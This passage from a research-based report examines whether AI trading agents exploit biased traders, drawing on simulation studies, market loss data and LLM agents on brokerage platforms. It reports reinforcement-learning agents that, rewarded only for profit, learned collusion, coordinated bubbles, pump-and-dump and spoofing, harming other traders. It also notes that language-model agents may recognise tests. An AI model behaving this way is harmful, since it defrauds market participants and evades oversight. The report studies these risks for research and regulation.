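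No money was at stake, though, and nobody chose an investment. The trial also counted switching from one bad option to another as a harmful move, which partly explains the neutral agent's high figure. Nor does the trial isolate cognitive biases. The agents could exploit a framing effect by presenting a drawback as a benefit, but they could also invent evidence, which can mislead even an unbiased shopper.

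*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with real stakes. Its nine studies tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, health and finance. The finance studies used simulated investment scenarios, according to Google DeepMind (2026), where the researchers work. After talking to the model or reading one-sided information cards, participants decided whether to commit money in line with their view. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the results varied by topic and country. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success, which fits the small contribution of tactics in Sabour's trial. The measure of success includes every change of mind, even those due to honest arguments.

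### Beating a predictable opponent

An agent may be able to exploit someone using only its own moves. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) proves this for repeated games like rock-paper-scissors. Both players choose from the same n actions, one player's win is the other's loss, and every action beats at least one other and loses to at least one. The exploiter sees what the opponent plays but doesn't know which actions beat which, and never learns who won a round. The opponent knows the rules but follows a fixed, biased strategy.

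The simplest such opponent always plays something that would have beaten the exploiter's last action. If the exploiter plays rock and the opponent plays paper in the next round, the exploiter learns that paper beats rock. By playing each action once, it learns a winning reply to every action. This takes n + 1 rounds in a game with n actions, or four in rock-paper-scissors. The exploiter then wins every remaining round by predicting the opponent's next action and playing one that beats it. After playing rock, for example, it predicts paper and plays scissors.

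Another opponent commits the gambler's fallacy, the belief that whatever has happened less often than expected is now due, so it guards against the exploiter's least-used action. Once the exploiter has learned the replies it needs, it stops playing one action. The opponent keeps guarding against that action, and the exploiter wins every round from round 3n onward. An opponent who plays whatever would have done best against the exploiter's entire history, like an investor who chases past performance, takes much longer to beat. With ten actions, the exploiter needs 29,525 rounds just to learn the replies.

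These results require the exploiter to know the opponent's strategy, or at least to have a suitable list of candidates. Prediction alone isn't enough, because an opponent who always plays the same action is perfectly predictable but reveals nothing about what beats it. Someone who always makes the best reply in rock-paper-scissors looks exactly like someone who always makes the worst reply in a game with the rules reversed, and the moves that beat one lose to the other. The proofs cover only completely consistent opponents, whereas the network fitted to human choices could only give probabilities. The opponents in the proofs also can't get tired of losing and leave.

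### From the laboratory to the market

The experiments with squares, symbols and conversation are relevant to interface exploitation because the software controlled what people saw or heard. A brokerage app has similar control. It records each customer's choices and controls when they see a bonus, a warning or a tip, although it can't control which shares will rise.

The trust game and the results of Blum and Dutz concern induced exploitation, since the agent influenced people only through its own moves. In the trust game, early generosity benefited the agent because the same person played again and knew who had repaid them. A trader in an anonymous market also controls only its own orders, but it usually can't tell whether it has dealt with a buyer before. If it pushes up a share's price to give trend chasers an early win, it bears the cost, and everyone else who holds the share gains too.

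None of these studies tested passive exploitation, which needs only the first half of Dezfouli's method, a network that predicts what people will do next. A trading agent can't see one person's history, so it would have to fit this network to the combined orders of many people. That may be less of a handicap than it seems, because the fixed reward schedule and the rearranged symbols worked well without adapting to anyone's responses. Unlike the laboratory adversaries, though, the agent would have to improve on the predictions already built into the current price to make money.

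An agent that tries to induce mistakes has an additional problem with its training data. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that a network fitted to ordinary behaviour may predict badly once an adversary pushes people into unfamiliar situations. Records of normal trading contain few examples of the price moves such an agent would create.

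## Do trading agents learn to manipulate biased traders without being told to?

In simulated markets, some do. Agents rewarded only for profit have inflated prices, or placed orders that they later cancelled, because doing so was profitable. Simulators also help with the shortage of training data, since an agent can repeatedly cause unusual price moves and learn from how the simulated traders respond. In the study most directly relevant to biased traders, by the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, agents learned to push a price up together and sell to feedback traders.

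### How Q-learning works

The three economists used Q-learning, which Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes as a table that the agent keeps and corrects. The table has an entry for every combination of a situation, or state, and an action. Each entry, called a Q-value, is the agent's estimate of the total profit that will follow if it takes that action in that state. After every trade, the agent blends its old estimate with what just happened:

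$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the profit just earned and s′ is the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on new experience. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later profit count slightly less. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries another at random, and does so less often as training goes on.

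The last term in the formula lets an agent learn to take actions that don't earn money immediately. Suppose an agent buys shares, feedback traders push the price up, and the agent then sells for a gain of 150. With α at 0.1 and no discounting, the estimate for selling at the raised price goes from 0 to 15. The purchase earned nothing by itself, but the next time the agent buys and reaches the raised price, the estimate for buying goes from 0 to 1.5. After many repetitions, both estimates approach 150. The agent now buys to sell to feedback traders, although nobody told it that such traders exist.

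### Agents that learn to hold back

In their first paper, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied whether Q-learning agents would collude in a market without feedback traders. The market has several speculators who know what an asset is worth, noise traders who buy and sell at random, and a large group of investors who buy more when the price is lower. A market maker sets the price, weighing the cost of holding inventory against the error in the price. The learning agents take the speculators' place. They cannot communicate, and their memory goes back only one period.

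A speculator who trades heavily on good information moves the price towards the true value, which leaves less profit for the others. A cartel would agree to trade less heavily. The agents ended up doing this without any agreement, and earned more than competing speculators would have. According to Goldstein, this happened when market noise was low or high, but not in between.

With little noise, the agents learned a price-trigger strategy. Each agent holds back as long as the price stays near the level expected when they all do. If the price strays too far, they all trade aggressively for a while, which cuts everyone's profits, so an agent that takes extra profit today loses more later. The strategy works only if the agents can tell from the price that at least one of them has traded too aggressively. Dou and colleagues proved that even perfectly rational speculators cannot sustain it when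 noise traders are very active, or when the other investors respond so strongly that the price stays close to the true value.

When there was a lot of noise, the agents traded cautiously because they had learned badly. Suppose a bold strategy earns either 50 or −30 with equal probability, for an average of 10, while a cautious one always earns 8. An agent starts with correct estimates and a learning rate of 0.5, and for simplicity it ignores future profit. One bad result cuts its estimate for the bold strategy from 10 to −10, so it switches to the cautious one and stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake. A good result raises the estimate to 30, but if the next result is bad, the estimate falls to 0 and the agent switches anyway. Bold trading is more exposed to bad luck, so the agents abandon it too readily, and they all profit when they all do this.

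Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". The same kind of learning error can also lose agents money. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, reports that Q-learning agents acting as fund investors withdrew their money too often, because each default they experienced lowered the value they put on staying invested. The ECB describes this outcome as intrinsically different from collusion, which benefits the agents. The results do differ, but the learning error looks much the same, and whether it makes the agents money seems to depend on what happens when they all become cautious at once.

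Both forms of collusion reduce liquidity and make prices less informative about what the asset is worth. Price-trigger collusion takes most of its profit from investors who respond only to price, while collusion through the learning error takes most of it from noise traders. Neither group needs to have a cognitive bias, since noise traders include people who sell shares for ordinary reasons such as paying for a new roof.

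### Planning a bubble

The second paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), also written with Goldstein and Ji, adds biased traders, called feedback traders, to a market with two other main groups. Arbitrageurs trade against mispricing, but constraints keep them from fully removing it. There are also a few informed speculators, each large enough to affect the market, and learning agents again play these speculators.

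These agents have a planning module that helps them anticipate how today's trades will change later conditions. Goldstein calls this version coupled Q-learning and the earlier one reactive Q-learning. The basic Q-learning formula already gives some weight to the future, but it works backwards from outcomes one step at a time. And an agent with a one-period memory can hardly follow a plan that takes many periods, such as buying now to sell much later.

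Goldstein says that after good news, the planning agents bought more than the news justified, so the price rose past the asset's new value. They then wound down their positions as the price returned to that value, and they profited from the feedback traders. Bad news can start the reverse cycle, in which the price falls too far and then recovers. These agents overreacted on purpose and prices became more volatile, whereas the agents in the collusion paper profited by reacting too little to their information, and prices moved too little.

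This is induced exploitation. In De Long and colleagues' model, competition among many small speculators eliminated the profit from buying early. A few large agents can keep that profit if they cooperate, but two things make cooperation difficult.

The first is time inconsistency, which means that a plan that suits everyone at the start stops suiting them once the bubble has formed. Suppose two agents split the trade in the earlier table, in which each share bought or sold moves the price by 0.01. They buy 50 shares each, and feedback traders then push the price to 102.50. If the agents sell together, each gains 75. If one sells all its shares first, it gains 87.50 and the other gains 62.50. Each therefore has a reason to sell first, but if both start selling before the feedback traders arrive, there is no bubble to profit from.

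The other difficulty is that some cheating is hard to punish. When the price is inflated, agents that hold shares can hurt a cheat by dumping them. But an agent can cheat at the beginning by leaving the expensive early buying to others. The price then stays close to the true value, so the others can't cause a large crash to punish it.

The agents overcame both difficulties with what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules. As in the earlier paper, cooperation depends on how the price moves, but the new rules are more complicated because they have to coordinate the agents both while the price is rising and while they sell. The agents arrived at these rules without communication or shared intent, which matters to the law on manipulation. They did so when feedback trading was strong, which makes sense because the profit depends on how much the feedback traders buy.

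The result is good evidence that such coordination is possible, but weaker evidence of how likely it is, because Dou, Goldstein and Ji built a market in which they could show mathematically that coordinated bubbles can be an equilibrium, meaning a pattern of trading that no speculator gains by leaving. Goldstein's account also doesn't include an estimate of how much the feedback traders lose.

### Pump and dump with nobody to fool

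An agent can also learn to manipulate a price alone. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a pump and dump, in which a trader buys to raise the price and then sells at the higher level. In the earlier worked example, this earned nothing without feedback traders, because purchases and sales moved the price equally. Tsaknaki and colleagues removed that symmetry. In their market, an order for v shares moves the price permanently by

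$$\theta\,|v|^{\delta},\qquad \theta=0.0001,\quad \delta=0.1$$

upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale. Because δ is well below 1, a large order moves the price only slightly more than a small one. Buying one share at a time, twenty times over, raises the price by 0.0020, while selling all twenty at once lowers it by only about 0.00013. Each order also pays a temporary cost that grows with the square of its size, so the trick works only in small amounts. By the paper's formula, buying one share at each of 20 steps and selling them all at the 21st loses about 0.105 on average. Buying 0.07 of a share each time gains about 0.0005.

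The agent had 21 steps and had to start and finish with no shares. Its only inputs were its holding, the time and the price. Its algorithm used two neural networks, one to choose the size of each trade and one to estimate how good that choice was. After 500 practice rounds, it had learned to buy for the first 20 steps and sell at the last.

Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a conventional method that was given the correct form of the price rule and only had to estimate its numbers from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. They then tested what each method had learned in 1,000 new simulations at three levels of volatility. The table gives the average profit per round.

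| Volatility | Learning agent (500 rounds) | Conventional method (500 orders) | Conventional method (5,000 orders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 0.0011 | −0.5942 | −0.4082 |
| 0.0030 | 0.0005 | −0.2562 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0020 | 0.0005 | −0.1071 | 0.0013 |

At the two lower levels of volatility, both less than a fifth of the highest, the agent's profit was too consistent to be luck. The conventional method needed calm prices and ten times as much data to beat it, because small errors in the estimated price rule led to expensive trades. At the highest level, a realistic one that the researchers took from Microsoft's share price in April 2018, the agent's profit was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

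The reward and the rules account for most of the pattern of buying and then selling, which makes it harder still to call this a discovery. The reward formula credited the agent for buying at each step, as the paper acknowledges, and when the researchers reversed the sign, the agent sold first instead. The rules also forced it to close its position at the end, so the agent mainly had to learn how little to trade.

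The market also contains no other traders, just a rule for moving the price. An earlier simulation by Takanobu Mizuta, which Tsaknaki and colleagues cite, is more relevant. Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which generates many strategies, keeps the best and varies them. The algorithm arrived at a pump and dump in an artificial market where trend followers reacted to its trades.

Some simulations that include a "manipulator" don't test whether agents learn to manipulate on their own. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained their manipulator on cryptocurrency prices and gave it extra reward for trading frequently. Its trades had no effect on the prices, so it could not have manipulated them.

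### A profit-seeking agent that learned to spoof

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tests whether an honest developer could produce a spoofing agent by accident. It is a cleaner test because the agent's reward was its profit in dollars, less a small charge for each request to the exchange. The simulated exchange had 1,010 other traders. Five hundred placed random orders around a private valuation, another 500 traded whenever the price differed from their own estimate of value, and the last ten were fast programs that predicted the next price move from the balance of orders in the book. These ten were the possible victims of a spoofer.

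Byrd first checked that spoofing would be profitable, using a program written to spoof. The program bought shares, placed large bids just below the best price and waited for other traders to raise their bids in response. Then it sold its shares and cancelled its large bids.

A Q-learning agent then took the program's place. It could buy at once, bid slightly below the current price, refresh or cancel its bids, sell, or do nothing. Each action is ordinary, and nothing in the reward favoured combining them into a spoof. After the agent had trained for ten simulated days, Byrd used a neural network trained to recognise spoofing to score its behaviour from 0 to 1. The agent averaged 0.755, against 0.842 for a fixed set of spoofing rules and 0 for an honest set.

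Spoofing was far more profitable than the honest alternatives. The honest rules made an average of $517 a day, and a Q-learning agent that could only buy, sell or wait made $405. The unrestricted agent made between $23,644 and $120,997, depending on the size of its bids. It also had occasional days of disastrous losses, probably when someone accepted bids that it needed to cancel.

At the agent's most profitable order size, Byrd's averages imply that the ten fast traders together lost about $5 million a day. The agent collected about 2 percent of that, and nearly all the rest went to the thousand slower traders. The slower traders probably gained by selling to the fast ones at inflated prices. Byrd suggests that they gained because the fast traders could no longer exploit them, but this fits the figures less well, since the fast traders as a group already lost a little money when nobody was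 spoofing.

The victims were programs that trusted the order book, and the least sophisticated traders gained. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that an agent can learn to spoof by itself, but it provides little evidence about biased people. Byrd also gave the agent a short list of actions after confirming that they could be combined into a spoofing strategy. An agent that had to choose every price and quantity would have many more possible strategies to search. The result has still influenced thinking about regulation. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) uses unprogrammed spoofing as the test case for a system of layered controls on financial AI.

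### From simulated markets to real ones

Goldstein argues that these experiments carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do. People may behave differently in a laboratory than in a real market because they know they are in an experiment or because the stakes are small. Algorithms "do not know the difference between the two", so Goldstein considers the results quite credible.

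This argument holds for the simple algorithms in the experiments, because a table of Q-values contains no information about whether the money is real. A language-model agent, however, may recognise a test from its description. The argument also covers only the agent, and what an agent learns depends on the market it was trained in. *Once Burned, Twice Shy?* (2023) trained agents with the same reward and actions in five simulated markets that differed in how often bubbles occurred. Agents that had never experienced a bubble became momentum traders, while those that had became value traders, who buy when the price is low relative to what the asset is worth.

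The feedback traders are the weakest part of the simulated markets because they follow a fixed rule that the agent can rely on in every round. Real trend chasers may run out of money, lose interest or become suspicious, although new ones may replace them. They may also buy later or less than the simulated ones did. An agent that learned to create bubbles in simulation could then do badly, as Dezfouli's adversaries did against opponents they had not trained on.

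Real markets are also more complex. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) compared learning agents with an ideal trader who knew exactly how the market worked, in a market calibrated to have realistic return patterns and in which trades moved prices. The agents behaved in broadly the right way but could fall well short of the ideal in degree. An agent with a roughly correct strategy might still profit from forecasting prices, but coordinating a bubble leaves less room for error because selling too late can turn the profit into a loss.

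In a discussion of *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Yang (2025) points out that the collusion results describe what the agents do once their learning has settled down. Reaching that point takes a great deal of trial and error in a market whose rules stay the same. On a real exchange, every experiment costs money and conditions may change before the agent has finished learning. This objection is weaker against a single agent with few options, such as Byrd's, which needed only ten simulated days. A firm can also train its agent in a simulator first, but the agent will then learn the simulator's mistakes too.

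Coordination needs the most favourable conditions. In the collusion experiments, every agent ran the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say this helps collusion but isn't necessary, and argue that real firms may end up with similar systems because they build on the same underlying models. They add that no firm would want to gain an edge with a better algorithm, since its rivals would follow until nobody made much profit. That seems to overestimate the firms' restraint, because a firm that upgrades first still profits until the others catch up, and the same temptation makes cartels hard to hold together.

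Human traders may also make manipulation harder. Goldstein expects them to stay in the market because they have information sources that algorithms lack. In slides for the ECB, Goldstein mentions early theoretical work suggesting that humans may keep an advantage in many cases. An informed person who sees a price climbing for no good reason can sell as it rises, if they have enough money to wait for the fall.

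Dou and colleagues report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has already approved an order type on the Nasdaq exchange that uses reinforcement learning, and that major hedge funds are adopting AI. But market data don't show which traders use which algorithms, as Goldstein notes, so nobody can tell from the data alone whether learning agents caused a real bubble. The data can show how biased traders fare, whoever they trade against.

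## What happens to biased traders in real markets?

Retail investors as a group lose money by trading, and one of the fullest records of these losses comes from Taiwan. Barber, Lee and colleagues (2009) studied the complete trading history of every investor there in *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* Trading cost individuals as a group 3.8 percentage points of return a year, while institutions gained 1.5 points. The individuals' losses equaled 2.2 percent of Taiwan's gross domestic product. *Individuals Lose Playing the Market*, a summary from the lead author's university, UC Davis, puts the total for 1995 to 1999 at $32 billion.

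Total losses don't show how much traders lost because of cognitive biases. Traders also lose money to trading costs and to counterparties with better information, and their account statements don't separate these causes. Suppose someone pays 10 for a financial contract that is worth 8 on average, plus 0.20 in fees. Of the 2.20 loss, fees account for 0.20 and the bid-ask spread for perhaps 0.30. The seller may have known before the buyer about news that lowered the contract's value by 0.50. The remaining 1.20 is the buyer's own mistake, such as overestimating a small chance of a large gain.

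The causes also overlap. People who overrate their own skill will trade more often, so part of their loss from this bias will be fees. A broker that encourages frequent trading can profit from the bias without taking the other side of a trade.

In the Taiwanese records, virtually all of the individuals' trading losses came from aggressive orders, which are priced to trade quickly. This suggests that they paid too much for speed or held mistaken opinions, but it doesn't rule out worse information, since people also rush to buy on news that the price already reflects. Faster traders are a less likely cause, because they would profit by accepting limit orders left waiting in the book after news had made them out of date, and limit orders accounted for almost none of the losses.

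### Options in India

India's market regulator, SEBI, has published much more recent figures on individuals who trade futures and options. A future is an agreement to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. An option gives its buyer the right, but not the obligation, to do so, in return for a fee. *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026) used records from 15 brokers that serve about 90 percent of these individuals. In the year to March 2026, 87.7 percent of the 7.9 million traders in the sample lost money after costs. The sample's combined net loss was ₹917 billion (roughly $10 billion), an average of about ₹117,000 per trader.

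Other countries report high loss rates too. Patankar and Rath cite a European review in which 74 to 89 percent of retail accounts lost money on contracts for difference, which are leveraged bets on price changes. They also cite the American derivatives regulator's finding that about two in three retail currency accounts lose money in a typical quarter. The products and periods differ too much to rank these loss rates against each other.

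Before costs, one side's loss on a future or option is roughly the other side's gain. The exchanges' records for the whole Indian market therefore show where the money went:

| Type of trader | Year to March 2025 (₹ billion) | Year to March 2026 (₹ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | −979 | −722 |
| Firms trading their own money | 460 | 445 |
| Foreign investors | 311 | 139 |
| Companies and trusts | 104 | 81 |
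| Mutual funds | 56 | 26 |
| Partnerships | 47 | 30 |

Ten of the firms trading their own money made about three-quarters of that group's profit in the second year. Accounts labelled as algorithmic earned 99 percent of the profits of both these firms and foreign investors. An account gets this label if it places even one algorithmic order in the year, so the figure doesn't prove that algorithms profit from human error. Individuals with the label lost ₹517 billion over the two years, although some had it only because their broker's software closed their positions automatically.

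The winners' profits also have several possible sources. The firms trading their own money are the market's main suppliers of liquidity, so they earn the spread on many trades, and they probably react to news faster than individuals do. SEBI has accused the trading firm Jane Street of manipulation. The profit figures don't separate these possible sources from the exploitation of biases.

Trading costs explain some, but not most, of the individuals' losses. In the year to March 2026, 82.1 percent of the sampled traders lost money before costs, and costs pushed another 5.6 percent into a loss. Recorded costs were about ₹249 billion, just over a quarter of the sample's net loss. Brokers' fees made up 44 percent of these costs, and a transaction tax another 27 percent.

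In futures, individual traders as a group mostly bet on rising prices, and their results followed the market. They made ₹37 billion when India's main share index rose 7 percent in the spring of 2024, and lost ₹81 billion when it fell about 15 percent in early 2026. In options, which account for 92 percent of their losses, they lost money in almost every quarter whether the market rose or fell, including ₹189 billion in a quarter when the index gained 9 percent.

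Steady losses look more like the result of overpaying for contracts, as people do when they overestimate small chances, than of misjudging the market's direction, which would have produced some profitable quarters. On the day an option expires, a small move in the index can multiply its price or wipe it out, and options on their expiry day made up 59 percent of trading in index options.

But an unbiased buyer can also expect to lose money on options, because sellers charge for bearing the risk of a sudden move. Someone who owns shares may gladly pay this charge as insurance, though most of the people in the Indian figures had little or nothing to insure. Of those who traded futures or options over the two years, 35 percent owned no shares or share funds at the end, and another 37 percent owned less than ₹50,000 worth. People with no shares to insure may still buy options because of bad advice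 or for entertainment, neither of which requires misjudging the odds.

SEBI released a second study at the same time, on how individuals trade. NISM's *The minds inside a derivatives account* (2026), a commentary from a training institute SEBI founded, attributes the findings to biases. In the study's sample, 93 percent of traders only bought options, which the commentary explains by a taste for lottery-like bets. It describes people who keep trading after years of losses as overconfident, and those who have lost the most as unwilling to accept past losses.

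The evidence fits a preference for lottery-like bets well, but its support for the other biases is weaker. For example, 91 percent of people with one year of trading made losses, compared with 96.5 percent of those with four consecutive years. If these figures cover each person's whole time in the market, most of the increase is arithmetic, because the longer someone makes bets that lose on average, the less likely they are to be ahead. Patankar and Rath found that 87.8 percent of newcomers lost money in a single year, compared with 87.7 percent of people who had traded before, so experience doesn't seem to make people better or worse at trading.

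The evidence on persistence has a similar problem. Among people who had lost more than ₹1 million over three years, 88 percent kept trading, and more than 95 percent of those lost again. NISM concludes that they wanted to recover their losses, but people who had made more than ₹1 million were just as likely to continue. People with gains or losses that large tend to trade a great deal, and heavy traders lose especially often whatever their history. About 95 percent of those who traded the most options lost money over the two years to March 2026. According to SEBI's press release, reposted by TaxGuru (2026), about 90 percent of people who lost in two consecutive years and then kept trading lost again, which is close to the loss rate for everyone. Past losses therefore seem to add little to a prediction that someone will lose, although a firm might still want to know who will keep trading.

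New traders in India more than replaced those who left in each of the ten years to March 2025. In the following year, after SEBI had restricted the shortest-lived contracts and the government had raised the tax, 4.6 million people stopped trading and only 2.1 million traded for the first time. Those who left were mostly small traders, though, and the value of the options that individuals in the sample traded rose 16 percent, so there was still plenty of money to be made from biased traders even though there were fewer of them.

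### Long shots on Kalshi

Option prices depend on complicated forecasts, so it is hard to show that a buyer overpaid. The contracts on Kalshi, an American prediction market, are simpler. Each pays $1 if an event happens, such as a particular actor winning an Oscar, and nothing if it doesn't. If people judge the odds correctly, contracts that cost 5 cents should pay out about 5 percent of the time.

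*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) compared prices with results for 46,282 contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025. Prices were fairly good forecasts overall, but cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied. On average, buyers lost more than 60 percent of their stake on contracts priced at 10 cents or less and made a small profit on those above 50 cents. Researchers call this pattern the favourite–longshot bias.

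A small error in the odds can cause a large loss on a long shot. If a contract that costs 5 cents and pays $1 wins only 3 percent of the time, its buyer loses an average of 2 cents, or 40 percent. The person on the other side pays 95 cents for a contract that wins 97 percent of the time, and gains an average of 2 cents, or about 2 percent. An agent that bets against long shots is practicing passive exploitation, and it must risk a lot of money for a small return that one upset can wipe out.

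Kalshi's records are unusually good at separating the causes of loss. They identify the maker of each trade, who posts an offer and waits, and the taker, who accepts it. During the study period only takers paid a fee, about 7 percent of the price of a cheap contract. That is far too little to explain losses of 60 percent, and makers also lost on cheap contracts although they paid no fee at all. Averaged over contracts of every price, takers lost 31.5 percent and makers 9.6 percent. (These averages count every contract equally. Measured in dollars and before fees, the gains and losses of the two sides cancel out.)

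Bürgi and colleagues then built a model in which people disagree about the odds. Those with the strongest opinions become takers because they would rather pay more than risk missing the trade. In the model, disagreement alone makes takers do worse than makers. To reproduce both groups' losses on long shots, the researchers had to add a slight tendency to overestimate small probabilities.

This is better evidence of a bias than the Indian figures, but it isn't conclusive. People with better information may have preferred to buy favourites, leaving long shots to everyone else. Kalshi also has a minimum price of 1 cent, so a contract with a 0.3 percent chance of winning is overpriced whenever it trades. The minimum doesn't explain why people choose to buy such a contract, though they may do so for fun.

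The buyers of long shots were not necessarily casual bettors. The records don't identify amateurs, but when Bürgi and colleagues grouped closing prices by the average size of the trades behind them, the group with the largest trades had one of the strongest biases. The bias also appeared at every level of trading volume. Many of these markets are too small to attract a professional, with a median of about $9,000 staked on a contract, but the bias persisted even in the busiest fifth, where the sums are far larger. It was weaker in the first months of 2025 than in the year before. In *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future*, Whelan predicts that such biases will keep declining, which would reduce what an agent could earn by exploiting them.

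### Professionals and algorithms in Copenhagen

The Indian and American records show who loses, but not whether the winning algorithms avoid the losers' biases. Liaudinskas's *Rationality and Disposition Effect in Algorithmic Trading* compares humans and algorithms directly, using every trade on Copenhagen's stock exchange in 2016 and 2017. The exchange records whether a person or a program uses each account. The humans were not retail investors, and most of those in the main comparison worked for large international banks.

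That comparison matched 126 humans with 52 algorithms that traded about as often, and all of them traded their firms' own money. Liaudinskas measured the disposition effect in much the same way as Odean. By the end of the day, the humans had realised 22 percent of their gains and 14 percent of their losses. The algorithms had realised 32 percent of their gains and 30 percent of their losses, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

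Of the 146 algorithms in the data, 25 consistently sold winners faster than losers, but their strategy was to bet that recent price moves would reverse, and they made money from it. Humans who showed the same pattern did worse than other humans, and no such strategy explained their behaviour. The same record of sales can therefore come from a bias or a sensible plan, which matters to anyone trying to identify biased traders from their orders, whether to protect or exploit them.

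Liaudinskas used the weather to separate psychology from other causes. A cold morning can affect a trader's mood on the way to work, but it doesn't change the spread or give anyone else better information. In the first hour of trading, the humans' disposition effect was about a fifth stronger on mornings colder than the median for their city and time of year, while the algorithms' behaviour didn't change. The extra effect among humans faded after 10:30, so mood accounts for only part of the bias, but this is the cleanest evidence of a psychological cause in any of these markets.

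The comparison is limited as evidence about AI because the algorithms probably followed fixed rules, while a system that learns from human trades might pick up human habits. An algorithm that lacks a bias also doesn't necessarily profit from other people's biases. Liaudinskas compared how the two groups behaved, not how much money passed from one to the other.

### What would reveal an exploiting agent?

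These market records show that people lose in predictable ways and that, in India, firms using algorithms collect much of the money. The records don't identify any AI agent built or trained to exploit biases, but such an agent could be among the winners without anyone being able to identify it.

An investigator looking for passive exploitation would need to know who was on each side of every trade over a long period. They could score each account for the disposition effect using its older trades, then see how much the suspected agent earned from each kind of account. If the agent makes 5 cents a share from everyone, it is probably earning the spread or reacting quickly to news. If it makes 5 cents from people with a strong disposition effect and 1 cent from others, in the same stock at the same time of day, it may be profiting from the bias.

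Biased people may also be slower or less well informed, so the investigator should compare different trades by the same person as well. Someone who sells shares every month to pay the rent is not making a mistake by doing so. If the agent earns as much from those sales as from the same person's hurried sales of shares that have risen in price, the bias is probably not the source of its profit.

Induced exploitation is harder to detect because the investigator has to show that the agent caused the mistakes. That requires a record of every order, including cancelled ones, and some periods when the agent was off for reasons unrelated to the market, such as a computer fault. If trend chasers regularly buy soon after the agent does, but buy much less in similar conditions during its outages, its orders are a likely cause. For interface exploitation, the investigator needs a record of what each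 customer saw before trading. The best evidence would come from a firm that had shown customers different screens at random, as app developers often do to test a new design.

An investigator could not tell from even a complete set of trades whether anyone had intended the result. They would also need the firm's internal messages and the agent's training data and reward. The reward may be of little help, since Byrd's simulated agent learned to spoof from one based on profit alone. A more useful test would be to run the trained agent in a simulator with biased traders, replace them with unbiased ones and measure how far its profit falls, although the test would be only as reliable as its simulation of human traders.

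Regulators are better placed than academics to do this work. Patankar and Rath linked individuals' trades, costs and shareholdings using each investor's identification number, and the exchanges already label algorithmic orders. A further label for systems that learn from experience would at least show which accounts to examine.

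## Are people protected if an AI agent trades for them?

The people in these market records placed their own orders. Since May 2026, customers of a large American broker have been able to have a language model place orders for them. An agent that doesn't factor in what its owner paid for a share might sell losers as readily as winners, leaving other traders with less to exploit. But language models learn from human writing, and they can acquire human habits or new ones.

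### What brokers offer

Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own agents on May 27. According to Robinhood's launch description (2026), a customer connects an outside agent and puts money into a separate account. At first, the agent could trade only shares. Robinhood notifies the customer of every trade, and the customer can disconnect the agent at any time. According to Robinhood's support page, *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can trade only in that account but can read the holdings and order history of all the customer's accounts. The separate account limits how much money the agent can lose, but it doesn't stop an AI provider from receiving the kind of record that reveals a person's biases.

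In late September, Robinhood began offering ready-made agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes a demonstration with a choice of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Luna, the cheapest, is free until the end of the year. Customers give instructions in plain English and can limit how much the agent trades at a time. Roberts also describes "Loops", standing instructions to check the market every morning or trade overnight, although Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, lists them as coming soon. The brokers eToro and Public and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase let customers connect outside agents too.

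Few people use these services so far. The Information reported that Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, largely to experiment. By late September the number had passed 150,000, or about half a percent of customers. Roberts reports nearly 30 million agent transactions a day on the platform, about 200 per account. These presumably include requests for data as well as trades.

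With the ready-made agents, the customer must approve each trade unless they turn this setting off. Robinhood warns in its customer agreement that an automated strategy can then keep trading until the customer pauses it, and that even trades the customer didn't anticipate are binding.

### Do language-model traders have human biases?

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, built markets in which every trader was a language model. Most had 20 copies of one model, and others had 12 copies each of two models. Every agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares, then traded for 20 rounds. Cash earned 5 percent a round. Each share paid either 0.4 or 1.0 a round with equal probability, and the experimenters bought it back for 14 at the end. The average payment of 0.7 was 5 percent of 14, the same return as cash, so a share was worth 14 throughout. The experimenters stated this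 value in the prompt.

The agents were 3.9 percentage points more likely to sell when the latest price was above the average price they had paid, after adjustment for differences between agents, rounds and simulations. An agent that expects the price to fall has a good reason to sell, so Ouyang and Sui also controlled for each agent's own price forecasts. This reduced the difference only to 3.3 points, and they interpret the remaining difference as a disposition effect.

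Some of this selling may be sound trading, though. Ouyang and Sui treated the four starting shares as if the agents had bought them at 14, their true value. An agent that never bought more therefore had a gain only when the share was overpriced. Suppose the price is 18 and the agent expects it to stay there. The share pays 0.7 on 18, or 3.9 percent, while cash pays 5 percent, so selling makes sense even without an expected fall. Controlling for forecasts doesn't remove this reason to sell.

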